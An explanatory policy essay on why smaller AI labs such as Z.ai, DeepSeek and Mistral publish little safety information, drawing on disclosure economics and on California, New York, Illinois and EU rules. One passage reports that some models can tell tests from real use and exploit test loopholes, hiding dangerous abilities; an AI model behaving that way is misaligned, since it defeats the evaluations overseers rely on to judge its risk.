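# Why public information about smaller AI labs is scarce, and how that limits assessing their safety

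## Which labs are meant, and what an assessor needs to know about them

AI labs are companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write text, answer questions, produce software and do many other tasks. A strong model might also help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, so governments, researchers and customers want to know what each lab does to find and limit such dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long accounts of their tests and precautions, and most public knowledge of these practices comes from them and a few other large companies. Many other developers publish far less. To judge how safely those developers work, outsiders have to piece together evidence from company accounts, press reports and their own tests of released models.

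A smaller lab is a developer of general-purpose AI models with far less revenue, staff and compute (the computing power used to train and run models) than the few largest developers. This definition is relative and has no exact cut-off. It doesn't depend on how capable the models are, because a company can be small by all three measures and still build models close to the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time.

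### Size and capability give different lists

Z.ai is the clearest case. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" (one that anyone can download and run) at its release on June 16, 2026, though still behind the best American models.

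Z.ai's accounts add more detail, but they can be hard to find because the company has used several names. It used to call itself Zhipu AI, and it published its 2025 results under a third name, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Revenue was RMB724.3 million, and the company spent more than four times as much, RMB3.18 billion, on research and development. It had 1,094 permanent employees at the end of the year. The accounts give only a rough idea of its compute. Capital spending fell by 84% to RMB74.7 million because Z.ai had moved towards buying computing as a service from other firms, and the fees for that service are included in the larger total for research and development.

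Z.ai has grown quickly since. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports half-year revenue of RMB954 million (about $142 million), more than in all of 2025, and describes a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Those chips run models for customers, so their number is a poor guide to how much compute Z.ai has for training new models.

Revenue, staff and compute are a better guide than market value to what a company can spend on safety testing now, because a share price reflects what investors hope for. Z.ai, for example, is large by market value. CAISI put it at $7 billion when its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July. A company valued that highly can, however, raise money quickly.

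A lab's size also does not predict how its models rank. In December 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the standings of open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare and rate models' answers. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI shared first place. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came behind 22 releases from five Chinese developers and one from the French company Mistral. Of the five Chinese developers, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are smaller labs, while Alibaba and Meituan are large internet companies. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such leaderboards, and OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so the ranking does not show that Z.ai is ahead of OpenAI overall. Still, two small companies ranked level with or ahead of Alibaba, which has its own cloud business to draw on.

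### Three groups of smaller labs

The first group consists of Chinese companies that release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's app, alter it, and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users who run the model on their own hardware can also get around the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or an output filter.

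The smaller labs meant here include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong exchange; The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom* reports Z.ai's results and gives MiniMax's stock code. DeepSeek and Moonshot are still private but preparing to list, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report from autumn 2026. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted StepFun among China's fast-growing start-ups with open models.

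DeepSeek comes closest to being too large to count as a smaller lab. The $15 billion it raised is one of the largest fundraisings in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* cites two unnamed people for its figure of $1 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year). DeepSeek had still not given details of the fundraising in late November, and the names of many investors emerged through business registration records, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Judging whether a private lab is small can therefore depend on leaks and registry entries, whereas Z.ai must publish accounts because it is a listed company.

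The second group sells models mainly to businesses and governments. *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* (Marchandon) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Cohere, a Canadian company with $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, signed a deal that month to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had already stepped back from building frontier models. The deal still needed regulators' approval. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) puts the combined company's staff at more than 1,000, about as many as Z.ai has. Writer, an American company, also sells its own models to corporate customers.

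AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that often appears in lists of this kind, no longer fits. In January 2026 it had about 200 employees and revenue of a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks*. In May it announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling models, which it called "not a sufficient source of income on their own" in a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. It still improves its language models, but its business is now software for managing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Assessments from 2024 or 2025 that graded AI21 as a seller of models therefore describe a business it has since closed.

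The third group is research companies that have released no model. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024.

The first two groups overlap. Mistral's entry on the Chatbot Arena list was an open-weight model, and Marchandon describes Cohere's Command models as open source. A company can also offer different kinds of access at once. Z.ai posts the weights of GLM-5.2, restricts what it considers its most sensitive cyber capabilities to security researchers whose identity it has checked, and is training a new base model that nobody outside the company can use. An outsider can find out different things in each case, so it makes more sense to sort by model than by company.

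### What labs publish when they publish

Large labs release most of their safety information in two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's report on one model and usually includes the results of safety tests. A safety framework is a published, company-wide policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts are still voluntary. A framework is also a statement of intent, so checking whether the company kept to it requires other evidence, such as the system card for a later model.

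Both documents rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. An evaluator might check whether the model can build a working attack on a flawed piece of software, or whether it can answer questions that someone making a biological weapon would need answered. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. They also warn that the tests are getting harder to trust. Some models can tell a test from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Reassuring scores in a system card are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, for large and small labs alike.

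### Six questions for an assessor

Someone assessing a lab's safety needs answers to at least six questions. The table shows which ones an outsider can answer without relying on the developer's word or on an informant.

| Question | Open-weight model | Model behind a paid interface | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Yes, by running it | Partly: filters may block some tests | No |
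| What does it refuse? | Yes for the downloaded copy; the developer's own service may differ | Yes, for the service as it stands on the day | No |
| What did the developer test before launch? | No | No | No |
| How does the developer secure the weights? | Irrelevant once they are public; no for the period before | No | No |
| How does the company use its models internally? | No | No | No |
| Who can stop a release? | No | No | No |

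CAISI's method shows why the first two rows differ between columns. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, which did not require Z.ai's permission. It cautions that tests of Z.ai's paid service, which it did not query, might give different results, particularly on safeguards. For the American models in the comparison, CAISI measured capability on special versions that had the outer layer of filters switched off and are not available to ordinary customers. An outsider with only a paid account may therefore get a refusal on a task that CAISI would find the model can do.

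The third row concerns what a company did before launch, which no test of the finished model can reveal. A model may refuse dangerous requests because the company worked carefully or because the training data happened to teach it to refuse. If a model answers such requests, the company may have found the problem and released the model anyway.

Open weights settle the fourth question only for the files already posted. The question still applies to Z.ai's next base model, because anyone who stole its weights could use them before the company had finished its own safety tests.

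The fifth question matters because a lab can use a model on its own software months before anyone else sees it, or without ever releasing it. Z.ai says in its interim announcement that an agent running on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, helped its engineers build the system that serves another model to customers. It also says it is using environments generated by its current models to train the next generation, with many engineers still involved. That is more than many companies volunteer, but it is Z.ai's own account in a document for shareholders, and downloading GLM-5.3 would not help anyone check it.

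The same document is unclear on the last question. Z.ai writes that external parties judge the balance between releasing capabilities and reducing risk, but does not say there whether any of those parties could have blocked GLM-5.2, or who inside the company could have.

### Disclosure and practice

A developer's disclosures can overstate or understate what it does in practice. When CAISI looked for Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it found scores for coding but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards, or resistance to agent hijacking. An assessor relying on published test results would have had nothing to record in those three areas. Yet later that summer Z.ai told its shareholders that, in cybersecurity, independent teams had evaluated its models before it posted the weights, and that it had worked with Chinese security firms to attack the models' safeguards. The passage describing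 these tests names no firm and gives no scores.

Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly and kept the results private. It may have run a few light checks that sound more thorough in a shareholder document than they were. Or it may have tested cyber capabilities well and biological ones hardly at all. Missing information can mean poor disclosure, poor practice or both, and an assessor can't tell which from the gaps alone.

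If a lab publishes no safety tests, that is still some evidence about whether it does them carefully. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a careful lab of that size would publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of careful labs publish their safety tests and 5% of careless ones publish something similar. An assessor who starts at even odds and then finds nothing should put the chance that the lab is careful at about 10%. If only 20% of careful small labs publish, and the figure for careless ones is still 5%, the chance falls only from 50% to about 46%.

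## Why a smaller lab gains little by publishing safety information

How often a careful small lab would publish its safety tests depends on what it gains and loses by doing so. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s in firms that know more about their products than buyers do. They start from an argument that almost every firm should disclose this information voluntarily. Not all AI labs do, and seeing where the argument fails for a small lab helps outsiders judge how much to infer from its silence.

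### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and students choose whether to show theirs. If only those above 3.8 do, everyone else is assumed to have the silent group's average, which is 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 would then do better by showing their grade. Once they do, the silent group's average drops to 2.45, and the students between 2.45 and 2.9 want to show theirs too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain.

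*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who may leave out facts about his product but cannot lie about it. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and assumes that anything he leaves out is very unfavourable. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best against it by reporting everything. If AI customers thought this way, they would treat a missing biological-weapons test as a failed one, and any lab with a passable result would publish it.

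The result depends on the strong assumptions that Milgrom's buyer can check each fact and can tell when the salesman is holding something back. But outsiders can't check whether an AI lab has reported every test it ran before launch.

Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. This version is closer to how AI companies launch models. For example, Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no scores for its cyber capabilities.

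*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, several of which fit AI safety badly. Unravelling requires quality to vary along a single scale, but a model may refuse to help with cyberattacks and still answer questions about pathogens. It also requires sellers to know the quality of their own products, which a lab learns only by testing. Disclosure must be free, and buyers must be willing to pay for any improvement in quality and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

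Buyers often seem too trusting when sellers withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used an experiment to study voluntary disclosure and attributed the gap between theory and practice to buyers who misread sellers' silence. If a lab's customers make the same mistake, the lab loses little by hiding poor results. A professional assessor may be more suspicious than an ordinary buyer, but a small lab probably cares more about its buyers.

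### When disclosure costs money

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure to the argument. This cost can be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the harm done when competitors learn it.

Suppose the quality of firms' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders value each firm at their best estimate of its quality. A firm of quality x that discloses ends up with x − c, where c is the cost of disclosing. A firm that stays silent gets the average quality of all silent firms.

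If every firm below some quality threshold T stays silent, the silent firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to T and averages T/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. The average quality of the silent firms is therefore c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Firms that stay silent | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
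| 0 | None, except possibly the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | Those below 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Those below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

The cost, c, is measured relative to what a lab could gain from a better reputation, so it depends on the lab's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full set of safety tests and a report on them cost any lab $2 million. A large lab might win $20 million more business with the best possible safety reputation than with the worst, so its c is 0.1. A small lab might win only $5 million more, so its c is 0.4.

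If publishing has a cost of 0.1, only a fifth of labs stay silent and their average quality is 0.1, so outsiders are right to think badly of them. If the cost is 0.4, four-fifths stay silent and their average quality is 0.4, not far below the 0.5 average for all labs. At that higher cost, a small lab with a quality of 0.7, which is better than most, would get 0.3 by publishing (0.7 minus 0.4) and 0.4 by staying silent.

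Silence from a small lab is therefore weaker evidence of bad practice than silence from a large one, and publication is stronger evidence of good practice. The small labs that publish at a cost of 0.4 all have a quality above 0.8 and average 0.9. At a cost of 0.1, labs with a quality as low as 0.2 also publish, and the average among those publishing falls to 0.6.

Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the original paper, that traders can't be sure whether a firm has withheld bad news or good news. In Zhu's example with a cost of 0.4, good news has to be very good before it is worth publishing.

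The calculation assumes that publishing costs the same whatever the results are. Smith notes that economists commonly criticise this assumption, and it is doubtful for AI. A lab that reports a serious weakness may lose customers and attract criticism, while a lab with good results faces neither problem. If publishing good results costs less than publishing bad ones, more labs with good results will publish, and silence will be a stronger sign of bad results than the table suggests.

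Smith also concludes that a firm that doesn't yet know its results would commit to never disclosing them, if it could. Investors in the model are right on average about silent firms, so disclosure moves value from firms with bad news to firms with good news without raising a firm's expected value, and the firms that disclose pay the cost. A lab deciding whether to start publishing system cards is in much the same position if it cares only about outsiders' opinion. Tests also help a lab find and fix faults, but it gets that benefit without publishing anything.

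### When outsiders don't know whether a lab has tested

Besides cost, uncertainty about whether managers have any information can stop unravelling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect the share price without changing what the firm will earn. In the model, as Smith presents it, a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for managers with no news.

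If quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure is free, Smith's general condition reduces to T = √p/(1 + √p), where p is the chance that a firm has no information. Informed firms with quality below T stay silent, and outsiders value every silent firm at T. T is about 0.17 if p is 4% and about 0.33 if p is 25%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4% of large labs and 25% of small ones release a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, and that these untested models are of average safety. An outsider should then rate a silent small lab's model about twice as highly for safety as a silent large lab's, because more of the silent small labs don't know how safe their models are.

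An assessor judging the lab's conduct should draw the opposite conclusion. Dye's uninformed manager has done nothing wrong, but a lab that releases a strong model without testing it has skipped work that a careful lab would do. A fifth of the silent labs never tested their models if the 4% figure is used, and half never did if the 25% figure is used. A small lab's silence therefore gives an outsider less reason to think its model is dangerous and more reason to think the lab never checked.

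### What publishing might cost an AI lab

None of this shows which costs affect AI labs' decisions in practice. There is also an objection to any economic explanation of their silence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they make public and found very large differences between them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

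That is good evidence against any explanation that applies equally to all developers, but weaker evidence against explanations based on burdens that differ between labs, because those would also produce large differences. The reasons below are of the second kind. Most are inferred from a lab's circumstances, and some fit particular labs much better than others.

A small lab may publish little safety information because testing takes money and specialist staff. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a lab needs people who can write suitable questions, judge the answers and keep both secure. A company with less revenue needs just as much of this work, so it probably takes up a larger share of a small lab's budget. This explanation is plausible for AI21 Labs before its layoffs, when five full-time testers would have made up almost 3% of its staff.

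Lack of money is a much less plausible explanation for Z.ai, which has a large research budget, or for DeepSeek after its latest fundraising. Both companies can pay for safety tests. If they publish no results, either they would rather spend the money on something else or they have results they prefer to keep private.

In the research that Smith reviews, a firm's willingness to disclose good news depends heavily on whether the news is also good for its competitors. A firm is happy to announce progress that makes rivals give up, but less willing to publish information that they can use.

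Most safety results are of little use to rivals. If Mistral reported that its model refused almost all dangerous requests, a competitor could not use that score to make its own model do the same. A description of the training data and methods behind the refusals would be more useful. Fear of copying therefore explains missing methods better than missing results. It is an even weaker explanation for developers of open-weight models, because rivals can already download and study those models, though not the data or process that made them.

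The best evidence for this kind of secrecy comes from other industries. Smith cites studies of companies that blacked out parts of the contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, and of managers who refused to give analysts amounts, places and dates. Among AI developers, Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025. A rival could use that number to judge how efficiently AI21 trains its models, but the change alone doesn't show that AI21 was worried about rivals.

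**Copyright.** A lab that lists its training data makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic, one of the largest labs, settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, about 14 times Z.ai's revenue for 2025. The settlement is firm evidence of this risk, but we can only infer that smaller labs keep quiet because of it.

Copyright is also a poor explanation for missing safety tests, because a lab can publish the results of a cyber evaluation without describing its training data. A few safety disclosures do involve that data. For example, a lab that removed dangerous biology papers from its training data would have to describe some of that data to explain the removal.

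Unravelling depends on buyers who will pay for safety. If they compare prices and coding scores instead, a lab earns nothing by publishing its safety tests. A lab that gives its weights away also earns nothing from users who run the model themselves, however much they value safety.

Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, including the smaller labs AI21 and Writer, disclosed considerably more than companies that sell to consumers or to both. This is consistent with companies disclosing more when customers ask them to, since corporate buyers can ask questions before signing a contract. But Mistral also sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues put it among the least transparent companies they scored. Their index also covers much more than safety, so business customers may be asking about data protection rather than weapons.

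Investors don't appear to have punished Z.ai for publishing little. Its market value rose about ninefold between January and July 2026. One share price during an AI boom is weak evidence, and the price might have risen further if Z.ai had published more. The company did mention outside tests to its shareholders, so it presumably thought some of them cared.

Silence can also be the better choice for a firm that doesn't know what its audience prefers, according to *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). This could easily apply to AI labs. A bank might like to read that a model refuses most questions about hacking, while a security company might choose another lab's model for that reason. A report that a model came close to a danger threshold could impress customers with the lab's honesty or frighten them away.

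The lack of an agreed format makes such reactions harder to predict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. A small lab that publishes nothing is therefore not breaking an industry-wide custom. If it does publish, readers may have little to compare its results with.

If a lab publishes safety information once, people may expect it to do so again. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which a seller with good results keeps quiet because it fears having to disclose worse ones later. A lab whose current model is too weak to be dangerous could easily publish reassuring tests, but people may then expect tests of its next model, which may be much stronger. The idea that any AI lab reasons this way is an inference.

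A lab may have tested its model and reported the results to a government that does not publish them. Cost is then no longer a good explanation for the lab's public silence, because it has already paid for the tests. It may have published nothing because it only had to report to the government. The public cannot tell this lab apart from one that did no testing.

Some labs may have nothing to publish because they haven't tested their models for safety. A lab may lack the staff, want to release the model quickly, or not believe the model could be dangerous. It may also prefer not to know the results. Dranove and Jin review work showing that when information is costly to gather, a duty to disclose it can lead sellers to gather less. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. An AI lab could do the same if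 it expects customers, courts or regulators to demand its results. A rule that requires labs to publish the results of any tests they run could therefore discourage testing unless it also requires the tests.

### Labs that nobody asks

How little a small lab discloses also depends on the people who collect the information. Wan and colleagues set out to assess "major" developers, contacting 23 companies and scoring 13. AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Mistral, Writer and Midjourney, which is best known for generating images, are the smaller companies among the 13. The others, including Alibaba, IBM and Meta, are much larger.

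Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Cohere were not scored, although Z.ai and Moonshot had the top-ranked open-weight models on Chatbot Arena at the time. Wan and colleagues contacted ten companies that they did not score, and some of these five may have been among them.

Similarly, in the policy report for California, Bommasani and colleagues name eight developers as examples of companies with frontier models in March 2025, and only DeepSeek counts as a smaller lab. This short list was not a survey, but lists like it influence which companies lawmakers and researchers think about. Journalists probably favour well-known companies too, since more readers have heard of them.

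Assessors have a practical reason to keep their lists short. Studying a small lab may take as much work as studying OpenAI, and fewer people will read the result. Dranove and Jin point out that collecting information about quality makes most sense when its total value to consumers is large compared with the cost. The 2025 index took its team a year, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies that did not supply a report, including DeepSeek and Mistral.

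Being left out matters because some labs publish more when someone asks. For the 2024 edition of the index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did. Three smaller labs, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, each received about half of their points for information they had not previously made public. They had this information and were willing to release it, so their earlier silence did not mean they had nothing to report.

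How far this applies to safety is uncertain. The new facts across all the companies were mainly about the human labour behind training data, the compute used for training, and the rules for using the models. A company can answer questions about those from its existing records, but if it has never run a biological-weapons evaluation, it would have to run one before it could report any results. The companies that agreed to take part may also have been more open than those that did not.

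The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its results. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher than those that didn't. A lab without a policy team might have to take an engineer off other work to do this, and if it doesn't, it could look more secretive than a larger company with similar practices.

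Software may make it easier to cover more labs. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for information about companies and found them useful, although people still had to review every item the agents retrieved. But an agent that searches public documents can only find what a lab has already published. It would not have found the new facts that AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer released in 2024, because those companies published them only after someone asked.

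## What laws, stock exchanges and journals make developers disclose

A few institutions can pressure labs to disclose information. California has required some AI developers to publish safety information since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025. Stock exchanges require accounts from listed companies, and a scientific journal can refuse a paper until it includes missing details. The American laws require very little of smaller labs, so some of the most useful documents about those labs exist because investors or peer reviewers wanted them.

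### Three American state laws

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It sorts developers by two numbers. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. This definition depends only on compute, so one of the world's most capable models could fall outside it if its developer trained it efficiently.

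The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All of Alibaba's revenue therefore counts for its model team, while an independent lab such as Moonshot counts only its own revenue unless an investor controls it.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious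 crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish a much less detailed report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most product pages already contain nearly all of this, and the report does not have to mention any safety tests.

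Smaller frontier developers have other duties. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for warning the authorities of a serious danger. This protection covers no one at a lab without such employees, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

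The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law but would not risk that penalty.

Officials will learn more than the public will. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers moved these assessments from the bill's public disclosures to confidential filings. The public will therefore see little of them, even for the largest companies, and smaller developers don't have to file them.

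New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same two thresholds. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. If a private company such as DeepSeek appeared on the list, outsiders could infer that it had passed both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. They could infer much less from its absence, because it might be below either threshold or might not have filed.

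New York originally planned to cover more labs. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the earlier version defined a large developer by compute, and lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Under the old definition, a lab with huge training runs but little revenue could have had to make the full set of disclosures, whereas now it has to publish only the more limited report. The office that administers the act may consider further publication requirements later.

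Illinois requires the most of large companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The thresholds are again the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one template. But Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules, and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with suitable redactions.

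An audit of this kind could reveal a gap between a company's policy and its practice. No smaller lab will have to undergo one.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts general-purpose models on the European market, regardless of its revenue or where it is based. It divides these models into two tiers.

Developers of any general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains. The main thing they must publish is a summary of the content used for training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations, a threshold low enough to include every lab discussed here that has released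 a model.

AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code's documentation measures do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions. Developers of these models must still publish the training summary, and the exception ends if a model reaches the upper tier.

That upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the act, regulators presume that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model in this tier itself and change the threshold as technology improves. Developers of these models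 must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a "small number of providers", according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways. Signatories still send their full safety reports to the AI Office, and they publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

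The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not demand documents or access to models until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It has therefore had this power for only a few months.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | What developers must publish | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million | Thin report on each model; above the revenue threshold, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
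| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million | As in California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit above the revenue threshold | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, lower tier | About 10²³ | No threshold | Summary of training content | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
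| EU AI Act, upper tier | Presumed above 10²⁵ | No threshold | Summary of training content; for signatories of the Code, safety summaries where necessary | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

### What a firm with Z.ai's revenue would owe

Z.ai's revenue for 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the American threshold. Its legal obligations therefore depend on its training compute, which outsiders usually have to estimate. The next table assumes that each law applies to Z.ai and that Z.ai has no affiliates with large revenues.

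| Compute used for the model | Under the state laws | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁵ | Nothing | Lower-tier duties, with the open-source exception if the licence qualifies |
| Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Nothing | Upper-tier safety duties, unless the company successfully contests them |
| Above 10²⁶ | Thin report, incident reports and whistleblower rules, without the civil penalties for large developers | Upper-tier safety duties, unless the company successfully contests them |

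The middle row shows the biggest difference. A company with Z.ai's revenue could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations under California's rules, while the EU would expect it to test the model for systemic risks. Z.ai would also get little help from the EU's concessions to small firms, because it has more than 1,000 employees and the EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250.

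When their laws take effect, New York and Illinois will look at revenue for 2026. Z.ai took in about $142 million in the first half of the year, so it would need about $358 million in the second half, roughly two and a half times as much, to reach the $500 million threshold. DeepSeek may be closer, since The Information put its annualized revenue at $1 billion, but the states count what a company actually received in the calendar year.

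A lab with no released model could have to disclose even less. The state laws require the public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning makes it available to others. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and kept it inside the company, it would have to report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it wouldn't have to publish a model report. With revenue below $500 million, it wouldn't need a safety framework either.

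A state may have trouble enforcing its law against a company based in Beijing, whatever the company's size. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Weights that anyone in New York can download probably meet that test, because the act counts making a model available for copying as deployment. But collecting a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States would be hard. Cohere and Mistral have customers and contracts in the places that regulate them, so regulators have more ways to put pressure on them.

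### The case for exempting small firms

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The economic argument is that compliance, like safety testing, takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, so applying the same rules to every company can protect established ones. If full compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and almost 5% from one of Z.ai's size. A start-up with no sales would have to pay with its investors' money before it had a product.

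There is also a safety argument for the exemption. If a small company's model is well behind the best ones, larger developers have already tested stronger models, so the weaker one probably adds little new danger.

Both are good arguments when a company is small and behind the frontier. But the revenue threshold also exempts small companies that are not behind. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, came from a company with a fifth of the threshold revenue. Such a model can add danger even if closed models are stronger, because users can remove its safeguards.

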